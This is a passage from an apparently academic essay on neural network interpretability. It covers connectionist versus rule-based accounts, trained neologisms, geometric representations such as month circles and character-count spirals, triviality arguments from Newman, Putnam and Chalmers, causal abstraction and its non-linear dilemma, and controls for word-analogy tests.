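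Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained a network that had no such rule. It received the sounds of a verb's root and produced the sounds of a past tense. It handled every verb the same way, with nothing to mark a verb as regular or irregular. It still went through the three stages, and like children it made more errors like *wented* later in learning.

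The errors come from overlap between similar verbs. Suppose the sounds that *come* shares with regular verbs add 3 to the score for an *-ed* ending, and the connections specific to *come* subtract 2. The total is 1, so the network produces *comed*. With more practice on *come*, those specific connections might subtract 5 instead, and the error would disappear. The network contains only connections of different strengths, even though it seems to overapply a rule and then learn the exception.

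Rumelhart and McClelland compare this to a honeycomb, an example they take from Bates. A rule can describe the regular pattern of the cells, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, and the rule isn't stored anywhere in the wax.

Some of their best evidence comes from cases where behaviour departs from the rule. People recognise letters more accurately in strings that follow English spelling than in random strings. But they recognise letters as accurately in SLNT as in SLET, although spelling rules would predict a difference because SLNT has no vowel and is therefore irregular. An earlier model by the same researchers, which had units for letters and words but none for spelling rules, produced the same result.

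Steven Pinker and Alan Prince called this position *eliminative connectionism*. According to *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021), they meant that symbolic descriptions of such a network would be only shorthand approximations. Plunkett likewise reports that connectionists, who model the mind with networks, regard rules as convenient approximations to something much more complex. Rumelhart and McClelland were more cautious than the label suggests. They agreed that rules describe people's language quite closely, and argued only that a mechanism could produce such language without storing the rules.

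McClelland and Patterson compare what the two sides predict about regular past tenses. If children learn a uniform symbolic rule, they should acquire it suddenly, and a verb's sound and meaning should make no difference. If they learn as networks do, learning should be gradual, and both sound and meaning should matter. McClelland and Patterson find that the evidence fits the network account. However, the rule they describe is very strict, and a theory that combined rules with memory for individual words could allow for some of these effects. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate.

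Implementationalists can always reply that a successful network must be carrying out hidden symbolic operations. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) objects that people use this reply to dismiss challenges without making any testable prediction. The objection doesn't apply to McCoy and colleagues, because their formula correctly predicted the effects of most of their edits to GPT-OSS. If the formula were only shorthand, it would be unlikely to predict so well. An eliminativist could answer that the tasks were unusually rule-governed, but would then need to explain the failed edits better than a symbolic account does.

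### Concepts without words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a newer argument about vocabulary in general in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They say that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Each has concepts the other lacks, and even those they seem to share probably differ in detail.

The clearest example for this view comes from chess. Researchers studying AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, found concepts in it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. People could learn these concepts even though existing chess terms such as "fork" and "pin" didn't cover them.

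Familiar words can also hide differences between human concepts and what a network represents. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found that a single number inside a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Researchers like to find human concepts in networks, and a familiar label makes it easy to stop looking once they have found one.

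One reply is that English can already describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but say it would be like having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. People would also be unable to form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". This makes their claim weaker than their title suggests, because existing vocabulary would then be inconvenient rather than inadequate. They also assume that human and machine concepts differ. The chess results support this assumption for a program that plays far better than people, but a model trained to predict human writing might have concepts much closer to ours.

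### Teaching a model a new word

The same paper proposed a way to create new words, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it more fully in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores a vector, called an *embedding*, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers add one new token, here called *zib*, give it the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate", and keep everything else in the model fixed.

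They then collect questions and add a request to each, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a zib answer." Each question is paired with a preferred answer that shows the concept, such as a single sentence, and a rejected answer like those the model usually gives. Training changes only the embedding of *zib* to make the preferred answers more likely. They use 2,100 examples for each concept, based on 700 questions.

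Next, the researchers ask the model what *zib* means, although it has never seen a definition. They call this *self-verbalization*. They either ask for synonyms or ask twelve open-ended questions, and a second model turns the answers into one long description. To test a description, they replace *zib* with it in the prompt and measure whether the answers change in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

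The model, Gemma-3-4B, normally wrote an average of 42.9 sentences per answer, while the training answers averaged 1.2. One of the synonyms it gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, 65 percent of the way to the training answers, even though the synonym had seemed to be a mistake. The same request reduced the median for another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, suggests that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because it also captures the terse tone.

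The full results use the same scale, on which 0 is the model's usual behaviour and 100 percent is the training data:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
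| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the trained words, but a description can pass this test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers recommended random words, strings of characters and misspellings. A model that followed it would certainly give wrong answers, and the score of 127 percent shows that the answers were even more wrong than the training answers, but not that they were wrong in the same way. The natural language autoencoder's score has a similar weakness.

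People chose all seven concepts and can easily name them, so the table shows that a new word can carry a human concept, not that models have concepts people lack. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept when they trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. Requests with the new word succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. In the earlier paper, a word for answers that Gemma itself rated highly had a smaller effect. Answers scored 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not good" ones.

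Researchers learn little about the model's existing vectors from a new word, even a successful one. The word is an extra input that causes a certain behaviour, and they still have to find out how the model produces that behaviour. More direct evidence against borrowed concepts comes from researchers who examined the vectors and found shapes in them.

### Adding on a dial

*Modular addition* is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The usual method is to add 5 and 9 to get 14, then subtract 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer that had learned modular addition used rotations on a circle instead.

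On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so five is at 150 degrees and nine is at 270. Adding these angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. There is no need to subtract 12 separately, because a full turn returns the hand to where it started.

A network has no dial, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine. Five becomes [−0.87, 0.5] and nine becomes [0, −1]. Two school formulas give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

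- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87

The result, [0.5, 0.87], is at 60 degrees, which is two o'clock again. To choose an answer, the network can score each hour by the cosine of its angle from 60 degrees. Two o'clock scores 1, but one and three o'clock both score 0.87. A second dial, on which each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, helps to separate them. One and three o'clock score −0.87 on that dial, so their scores on the two dials add up to zero, while two o'clock's add up to 2. The next-highest totals are 1, for four o'clock and midnight.

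Someone looking inside the network for the number 14 or a step that subtracts 12 would have found neither. In this case, geometry, rather than the textbook procedure, explains the calculation.

### A circle the model does not add with

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that in large language models, the vectors for the days of the week also form a circle in their usual order, as do the vectors for the months. This suggested that a model might work out "six months after August" by rotating August's vector halfway around the circle.

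Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* using Llama-3.1-8B, which answers such questions correctly 82 percent of the time for months and 92 percent for weekdays. They found that the model uses the textbook procedure. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

They found this by copying part of a vector from one prompt to another. When they copied the part that held the answer to "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" to an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The copied vectors also distinguished 9 from 21, which would be the same point on a circle of twelve months because both correspond to September.

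This also explains some of the model's wrong answers. When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model might give the wrong month even though it had correctly calculated 30. In 63 percent of such errors, copying the vector into an addition problem revealed the right sum. A probe also found the month circle where the question names the month, but where the model answers, the circle didn't reliably appear until several layers after the addition.

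The addition itself does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle with period 10 is like a dial with ten positions, on which 14 is at 4. On a dial with two positions, 14 is at 0 because it is even. Larger dials distinguish 14 from 24. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these dials on ordinary sums and used them to edit questions about months. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and these edits generally worked. But they had to be ten times stronger than the model's own values, which suggests that other parts of the vectors also matter.

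Schoolbook arithmetic correctly describes the steps Llama takes, and geometry describes how it carries out one of them. Anyone who inferred the procedure from the most visible shape, the circle of months, would have arrived at the wrong one.

### Counting characters along a curve

Geometry has a clearer success in a study of a different task. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To continue such a document correctly, a language model has to work out whether the next word will fit, but its input is a series of tokens, not an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the line has 42 characters so far, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new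 line.

The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve that twists like a spiral staircase, and six dimensions account for 95 percent of their variation. A simple probe that treated the count as a position on a straight line could predict it almost perfectly, even though the vectors were not arranged in a line.

The curve matters because the model has to compare two quantities, the current count and the line width. Suppose each character is 6 degrees on a dial. A width of 50 is at 300 degrees and a count of 42 is at 252. If part of the model turns every count forward by 48 degrees, 42 lines up with 50, and the match signals that eight characters are left. The same turn lines up 32 with 40, so it works for any width. If counts were single numbers, the model could only compare them by multiplying, and the product would keep growing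 as the line got longer instead of peaking at the right moment.

Haiku does something similar on its more complicated curve. Several of its *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, turn the curve by different amounts. One head alone would not distinguish 5 characters left from 17, but together the heads cover the whole range. After finding the first such head, the researchers correctly predicted there would be others.

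To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it. This made predictions much worse where a line break was due and had little effect elsewhere. They then subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count, which changed the model's prediction about the line break. They also produced something like an optical illusion using the symbols @@, which in some computer files mark a place from which to start counting. Inserting these symbols into ordinary text diverted the attention of the relevant heads and disrupted the model's prediction.

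The researchers first used the conventional method of choosing quantities and training probes for them, which worked badly. They hadn't realised that the model represents the character count separately from the line width, and they were looking for straight lines. They made progress only after an automatic method found parts of the vectors that responded to particular ranges of counts. This is good evidence for deriving concepts from the network, though "character count" and "line width" are still human terms.

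### Circles from word counts

Why would a model arrange the months in a circle if it doesn't use the circle to add? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape from how often words appear near each other. If P is how often two words do so and Q is how often they would by chance, the pair's score is

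(P − Q) ÷ ½(P + Q)

A pair scores 1 if it appears together three times as often as expected by chance, 0 if it appears as often as expected, and −1 if it appears a third as often.

Simple programs such as word2vec learn embeddings that roughly reproduce these scores. When one multiplies the matching numbers in two words' vectors and adds the results, the total is close to the pair's score. Suppose the name of each season scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons before and after it, and −1 with the opposite season. These vectors fit perfectly:

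- spring [1, 0]
- summer [0, 1]
- autumn [−1, 0]
- winter [0, −1]

They form a circle in the right order, although the program knows nothing about the year except which words appear together.

The circle appears because each score depends only on how far apart the seasons are. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the scores for things that recur depend only on the distance between them, the vectors consist of waves. The slowest wave is usually the largest and produces a circle, while the faster ones add ripples. Historical years don't recur, so they form an open curve. Places form something like a map. The predicted shapes closely match the vectors in programs trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to many other kinds of symmetry, with circles as a special case.

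Karkada and colleagues also deleted every record of two months appearing together, and the months still formed a circle because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Such words were enough to put the months in order, but words with no season, such as the numbers "one" to "seventeen", were not.

These proofs apply only to simple word embeddings. The theory doesn't explain how large language models adjust their vectors to the context. For example, the circle becomes clearer from layer to layer when the prompt shows that "May" is a month. The theory also doesn't yet cover hierarchies, in which one category contains another.

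Even so, the result weakens any argument that infers a model's procedure from the shape of its representations. A circle can appear because of the text a model learned from, whether or not the model rotates anything. Together with the findings about Llama, this gives researchers reason to be cautious when they look for geometry as well as when they look for grammar. The result also fits Rumelhart and McClelland's statement that their verb network merely reflected statistical relationships among the forms it had learned.

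### Whether geometry is another analogy

A defender of analogies could reply that a circle is also a borrowed concept. Saying that the months lie on a circle means pairing each month with an angle and each interval with a turn, which is the same kind of correspondence as the one between words and grammatical roles. Storan and colleagues take their source system from the mathematics of symmetry. Gurnee and colleagues also borrow from neuroscience when they compare parts of Haiku's vectors to *place cells*, brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular location. Even the new words that Hewitt and colleagues trained needed explanations, which were in English.

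If this is right, the dispute is about which source system to choose. Geometry has a clear advantage because vectors already have distances and angles, and an attention head can literally rotate vectors. Researchers don't have to argue that these features carry over, as they do with subjects and verbs. But a geometric description doesn't specify what a vector represents. Twelve points on a circle could represent months, hours or musical notes, and the researchers had to use ordinary words to say which.

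The two can also be combined. A tensor product representation can use any vectors for its fillers, so the vectors for digits in grammatical or numerical roles could lie on circles. McCoy and colleagues' formula did worst on new combinations in arithmetic, and Feucht and colleagues found circles being used in arithmetic. The two groups studied different models, so this is only a suggestion.

Anyone who makes this reply has to give up the idea that language has special status. Language becomes one candidate among several, and it has to explain a given set of vectors better than the others do. Researchers also can't assume they know the right source system in advance, as the failed probes for line width showed.

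If every mathematical description counts as an analogy, then astronomers explain orbits by analogy with ellipses, and saying that interpretability works by analogy tells us almost nothing. The claim is informative only when the source system leads to predictions that researchers wouldn't otherwise have made. For example, the rotation account led to the prediction of more attention heads, and the comparison with human learners led Conklin and Smith to predict that smaller networks would produce more regular codes.

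Eliminativists can accept most of this. Rumelhart and McClelland described their own network mathematically, and objected only to treating a rule as part of the mechanism when it merely describes the results. Haiku's rotations are part of the mechanism, because the network's weights perform them. A grammatical role could be too, if researchers found the operations in a network that create and use it.

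## The view that the analyst supplies the structure

Explanations that describe a network in terms of grammatical roles, dials or spirals rely on a correspondence between those structures and the network. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that finding such a correspondence shows much about the network. If analysts can choose the correspondence freely enough, they can find almost any structure in almost anything, and the structure they find comes from their choice.

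The mathematician Max Newman made a version of this argument in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell held that we can learn from physics only the structure of the world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or relations are. Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing, because any collection of objects has every structure that its size allows.

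Suppose someone claims that four coins in a drawer have the structure of a small family tree, with one parent, two children and one grandchild. To a logician, any set of pairs is a relation, so the pairs (penny, nickel), (penny, dime) and (dime, quarter) are enough to make the claim true. It would be equally true of four planets. We learn from it only that there are at least four coins. We would need to know more than structure to limit the claim to important relations, because structure alone doesn't determine which relations are important.

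Russell is usually thought to have conceded the point in a letter to Newman that April, but Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) that the published letter is missing a crucial "not".

### A flowerpot that computes AND

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. Suppose a flowerpot has a different temperature in each of four successive minutes. An analyst assigns two inputs to each minute and then decides which temperatures to read as 1 and which as 0.

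| Minute | Temperature | Inputs assigned | Read as AND | Read as OR | Read as XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1° | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.4° | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 18.2° | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 18.7° | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pot computes AND if only 18.7° counts as 1, and OR if only 18.1° counts as 0. There are 16 ways to label four temperatures with 0s and 1s, one for each possible logic gate with two inputs, so by this standard any pot with four different temperatures computes all of them.

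Putnam's own argument was about *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a fixed number of states and rules for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument with an example. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical condition twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Let A stand for all its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for all the others. The rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every such automaton.

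Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also get the unobserved transitions right. If the machine has a rule that C leads to D, it must be true that the rock would go into D if it were in C, even if it never is. Putnam's labels cover only what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. The flowerpot fails for the same reason. If the inputs in the fourth minute had been 0 and 1, an AND gate would have produced 0, but the pot would still have been at 18.7°.

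However, Chalmers also repaired Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The analyst labels the clock's successive states A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D and so on when it is at 2. With these labels, the rock would go from C to D if the dial were at 2. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

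The trick is harder with automata that take inputs, but a system that also keeps a record of everything it has received can implement any automaton with the same outputs. For example, a device with a dial and such a record that always outputs 0 could count as a machine that tests whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but accepted it for automata of this kind.

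His solution was to describe computation with machines whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must be able to vary independently and affect one another as the machine's rules require. Very few systems have the structure needed to implement a complex machine of this kind. But the solution depends on separate regions, and a neural network usually spreads each piece of information over many neurons.

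### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether a neural network meets a requirement like Chalmers's. Researchers write an algorithm as a set of variables, pair each variable with part of the network, and check whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a system to implement a computation.

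One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (V) and whether the second pair matches (W), then answers "yes" if V and W are equal.

For *circle circle, star square*, V is true and W is false, so the algorithm answers "no". For *moon heart, cross cross*, V is false. If we copy this value of V into the first problem, V and W are both false, and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". A researcher then copies the part of the network paired with V from its run on the second problem into its run on the first. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", it matches the algorithm's. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these interventions for which the two answers match.

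A perfect match satisfies the equation

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network N, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm A, and τ translates the network's state into the values of the algorithm's variables. In other words, changing the network and then translating its state gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

In earlier research on a network trained on this task, Geiger and others could not find a group of neurons that corresponded to V. They found a match only after rotating the representation space. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which converts each vector into a new one where V has its own numbers. They swap those numbers and convert the vector back. The definition allows any reversible map, however complicated, so it drops Chalmers's requirement that each variable have its own region.

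### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs, as one can with strings of text.
- Every layer gives every input a different vector.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one vector that leads to it.
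- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The match covers all swaps between values that come from actual inputs. Roughly, the second assumption means that a map could work like an enormous lookup table that assigns the correct V and W to each input's vector. The third means that after any swap, some vector produces the algorithm's answer, and the map can convert the swapped values into that vector. As with the flowerpot, the only requirement for assigning the labels is that there are enough different states.

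The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it does not claim that every network runs every program. In this respect it resembles the prime-testing machine. Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem stronger than the older arguments because the match holds under interventions, and many people had expected such causal requirements to rule out trivial matches.

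A map that exists in principle could still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as *Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to*, which should continue with *Juana*. Their algorithm used a single variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then chose the other person.

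The largest model began to succeed at this task only after about 3,000 training steps. But with a complicated enough map, the algorithm matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The algorithm also matched models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, although less closely once they were fully trained. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, and since they couldn't find the right name, the map must have supplied much of the answer.

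A researcher would probably notice the problem in these cases, because the algorithm always chooses the right person and the models often don't. If a network does perform the task, the researcher would not see this mismatch in its ordinary behaviour.

Differences between layers that appeared with simple maps also disappeared with more complicated ones. In a small network trained on a version of the shapes task, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held V and W. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The match for one algorithm, which only copied the first shape, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

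Researchers could avoid the theorem by using only linear maps, but they might then miss information that a network stores in another way. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues found that small networks trained to repeat sequences stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a length, which a linear map can't separate. But if researchers allow every map, they will find whatever structure they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

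### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without such flexible maps, many explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this as a question of *identifiability*, or whether the available evidence singles out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

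They first searched for *circuits*, subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the interpretations of the neurons before it. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Suppose a neuron's values for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If every value above 0.2 counts as 1, the neuron computes OR. With a cut-off of 0.7 it computes AND, and with a cut-off of 0.45 it copies the first input. The analyst has the same freedom here as with the flowerpot's temperatures, although the neuron's values do depend on its inputs.

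Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and testing where in the network it might be by swapping activations between runs on different inputs. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so these tests could not show which one the network used, or where.

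In further experiments with several simple gates, Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2 percent had only one match with an algorithm.

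These tasks are an extreme case. A two-input gate has only four possible input combinations, apart from a little added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so richer tasks may narrow the choice. But making the network larger doesn't obviously solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

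They also ask whether it matters that a network can be explained in several ways. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world with different quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept rival explanations. Someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses can't accept them, because they contradict that claim.

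### Explanations as statistical estimates

A proposal for dealing with such rivals takes its name from a neuroscience experiment. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found locations in the brain that seemed to respond. It had tested so many locations that a few passed by chance, and it did not correct for this.

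*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of networks need the same statistical discipline. An explanation should be an estimate, like the average height of a population, which a researcher infers from limited data and reports with its uncertainty. The researcher first states three things: which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The *risk* of an explanation e is then

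L(e) = average of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures the error on one question and the average runs over all the questions. For swaps, D can be 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they don't, so L(e) is 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy. If two accounts of a network each predict 97 of 100 swaps, both have an estimated risk of 0.03. The researcher should then report both, unless more data separates them. The task is identifiable only if a single explanation has the lowest possible risk, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

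The researcher should also test the result against specific alternatives, such as a partly trained network, or the same network with one block of its weights reset. If the real network scores higher than all 20 versions drawn from one alternative, the p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. Each alternative tests something different. Resetting one block, for instance, shows whether the result depends on what that block learned.

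The paper distinguishes two reasons for having too many explanations. In *underspecification*, the data are too weak to choose between the explanations the researcher allows, so the remedy is to allow fewer. In *overdetermination*, a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and the researcher needs more varied interventions to tell them apart. Asking fewer questions never helps when the explanations fit perfectly, since each would still fit.

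This framework doesn't determine which explanations researchers should allow, so someone could draw up a short list that guarantees the selection of a favoured explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this limitation and asks only that researchers publish the list, so that readers can treat it as an assumption and not as a finding. Publishing the list is an improvement, but it doesn't settle which assumptions are reasonable.

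### Which restrictions can be justified

Many researchers decide in advance to use only linear maps. They have good reason to, whatever they hope to find, because each layer of a network begins with a linear map, so later layers can easily use any variable that such a map can isolate. A hypothesis can also fail under this restriction. Many of McCoy and colleagues' role schemes, for example, fitted badly under a formula that is even stricter.

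The further claim that networks store all their variables linearly is harder to justify. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but most of the research they cite searched with linear maps, which would probably miss such a variable. So although a linear map can support the claim that a variable is present in a form the network can easily use, failing to find one doesn't show that the variable is absent.

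One could instead allow any map that picks out natural parts of a network. Chalmers considered a similar reply to Putnam and rejected it, because he saw no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

Others would allow any map but prefer simple ones, which would exclude some strange cases. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the answer to the shapes task in a single step from all four shapes. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses the record. If we define W as "the record agrees with the answer", W is always true when the second pair matches, and the circuit then counts as implementing the algorithm that compares V with W. But to change V without changing W, a researcher has to rewire the circuit rather than just alter a stored value.

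Simplicity also seemed to help with the sentences about Juana and Kristi. Linear maps matched the largest model almost perfectly only when it was fully trained, and their accuracy over training roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes the linear account attractive, but they can't give a formal reason to prefer it. Researchers would need to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, a question that an earlier debate about probes never settled.

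Geiger and colleagues offer some independent support for preferring simple explanations, since there is evidence that networks learn compact solutions when they generalise well. This gives researchers a reason to try simple algorithms first, but it doesn't help them choose between equally simple ones, such as the two recipes for XOR above, which each use three gates if negations don't count. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

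The best-supported requirement is that an explanation must succeed on cases the researcher didn't use to find it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an orchid that Charles Darwin saw in 1862 to illustrate the value of predicting new cases. The orchid's nectar was at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, so Darwin predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than forty years later. Predictions like this can fail, and testing one about a network requires no assumption about how the network stores information.

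It matters how the new cases differ from the old ones. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on new sentences, even in models that couldn't do the task, but failed when the sentences contained names that were not in the maps' training data. Their algorithm had a variable for the order of the two people, and a map that has really found this variable should work whatever the people are called. Researchers can therefore use the explanation to work out which changes shouldn't matter, and then test those.

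Geiger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a child who solves the shapes task. If the child really compares V with W, she should also be able to solve the task with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and others used variables found with linear maps to predict how language models would behave on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

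This requirement extends Chalmers's demand for correct unobserved transitions to inputs the analyst has never tried. It excludes maps that only reproduce the examples they were fitted to, but it can't be used to choose between two explanations that predict the same result in every case.

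## Does the structure outdo random networks and random labels?

When researchers find grammatical roles or spirals in a network's vectors, the network may have learned that structure in training. The structure may also have been in the text already, or have come from a flexible analysis tool or a reader who sees patterns easily. The five views disagree first about how often each of these happens. Controls help test these explanations by removing one possible source at a time. For example, if a structure remains after a researcher undoes the network's training, the training wasn't needed to produce it.

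### King, queen and the excluded words

The best-known evidence for orderly word vectors is the analogy in which *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, gives *queen*. Researchers test word vectors on thousands of such analogies. For each one, a program does the arithmetic and returns the word whose vector is closest to the result. By convention, it may not return any of the three input words.

Tal Linzen's *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies* (2016) showed how much of the success depends on that convention. Suppose *king* is (10, 1), *queen* is (10, 2), *man* is (1, 1) and *woman* is (1, 1.2). Then *king* − *man* + *woman* is (10, 1.2), which is 0.2 away from *king* and 0.8 away from *queen*. The closest word is *king*, but the convention excludes it, so the program returns *queen*. This counts as correct even though the step from *king* to *queen* is five times as long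 as the step from *man* to *woman*.

In this example, *man* and *woman* don't affect the answer. A program that ignored them and returned the nearest neighbour of *king* would also give *queen*. So would a program that reversed the step, since *king* − *woman* + *man* is (10, 0.8) and the closest word other than *king* is still *queen*. Linzen proposed rules like these as baselines. The nearest-neighbour rule did well on some relations, such as singular and plural nouns. Accuracy fell sharply when programs were allowed to return the words in the question.

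The convention also distorted research on bias in word vectors, as Malvina Nissim and others pointed out in 2020. If the question is "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?", a program that can't return *doctor* has to return another word, perhaps *nurse*, even if *doctor* is the closest match.

Comparing the steps themselves avoids these problems but still needs a control. Countries and cities occupy different regions of the space, so the step from any country to any city points in roughly the same direction. Suppose *France* is (0, 0), *Paris* (5, 1), *Japan* (0, 3) and *Tokyo* (5, 4). The two correct steps are both (5, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1. If we pair France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris, the steps are (5, 4) and (5, −2), which still have a similarity of 0.49. The evidence for a regular relation between countries and capitals is the difference between 1 and 0.49.

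Louis Fournier, Emmanuel Dupoux and Ewan Dunbar (2020) measured regularity in this way in *Analogies Minus Analogy Test*. They agreed that the standard test was flawed, but found that several popular sets of word vectors did contain regular steps. So part of the original claim holds, although high scores on analogy questions made the vectors look more regular than they were.

### Random labels for a probe

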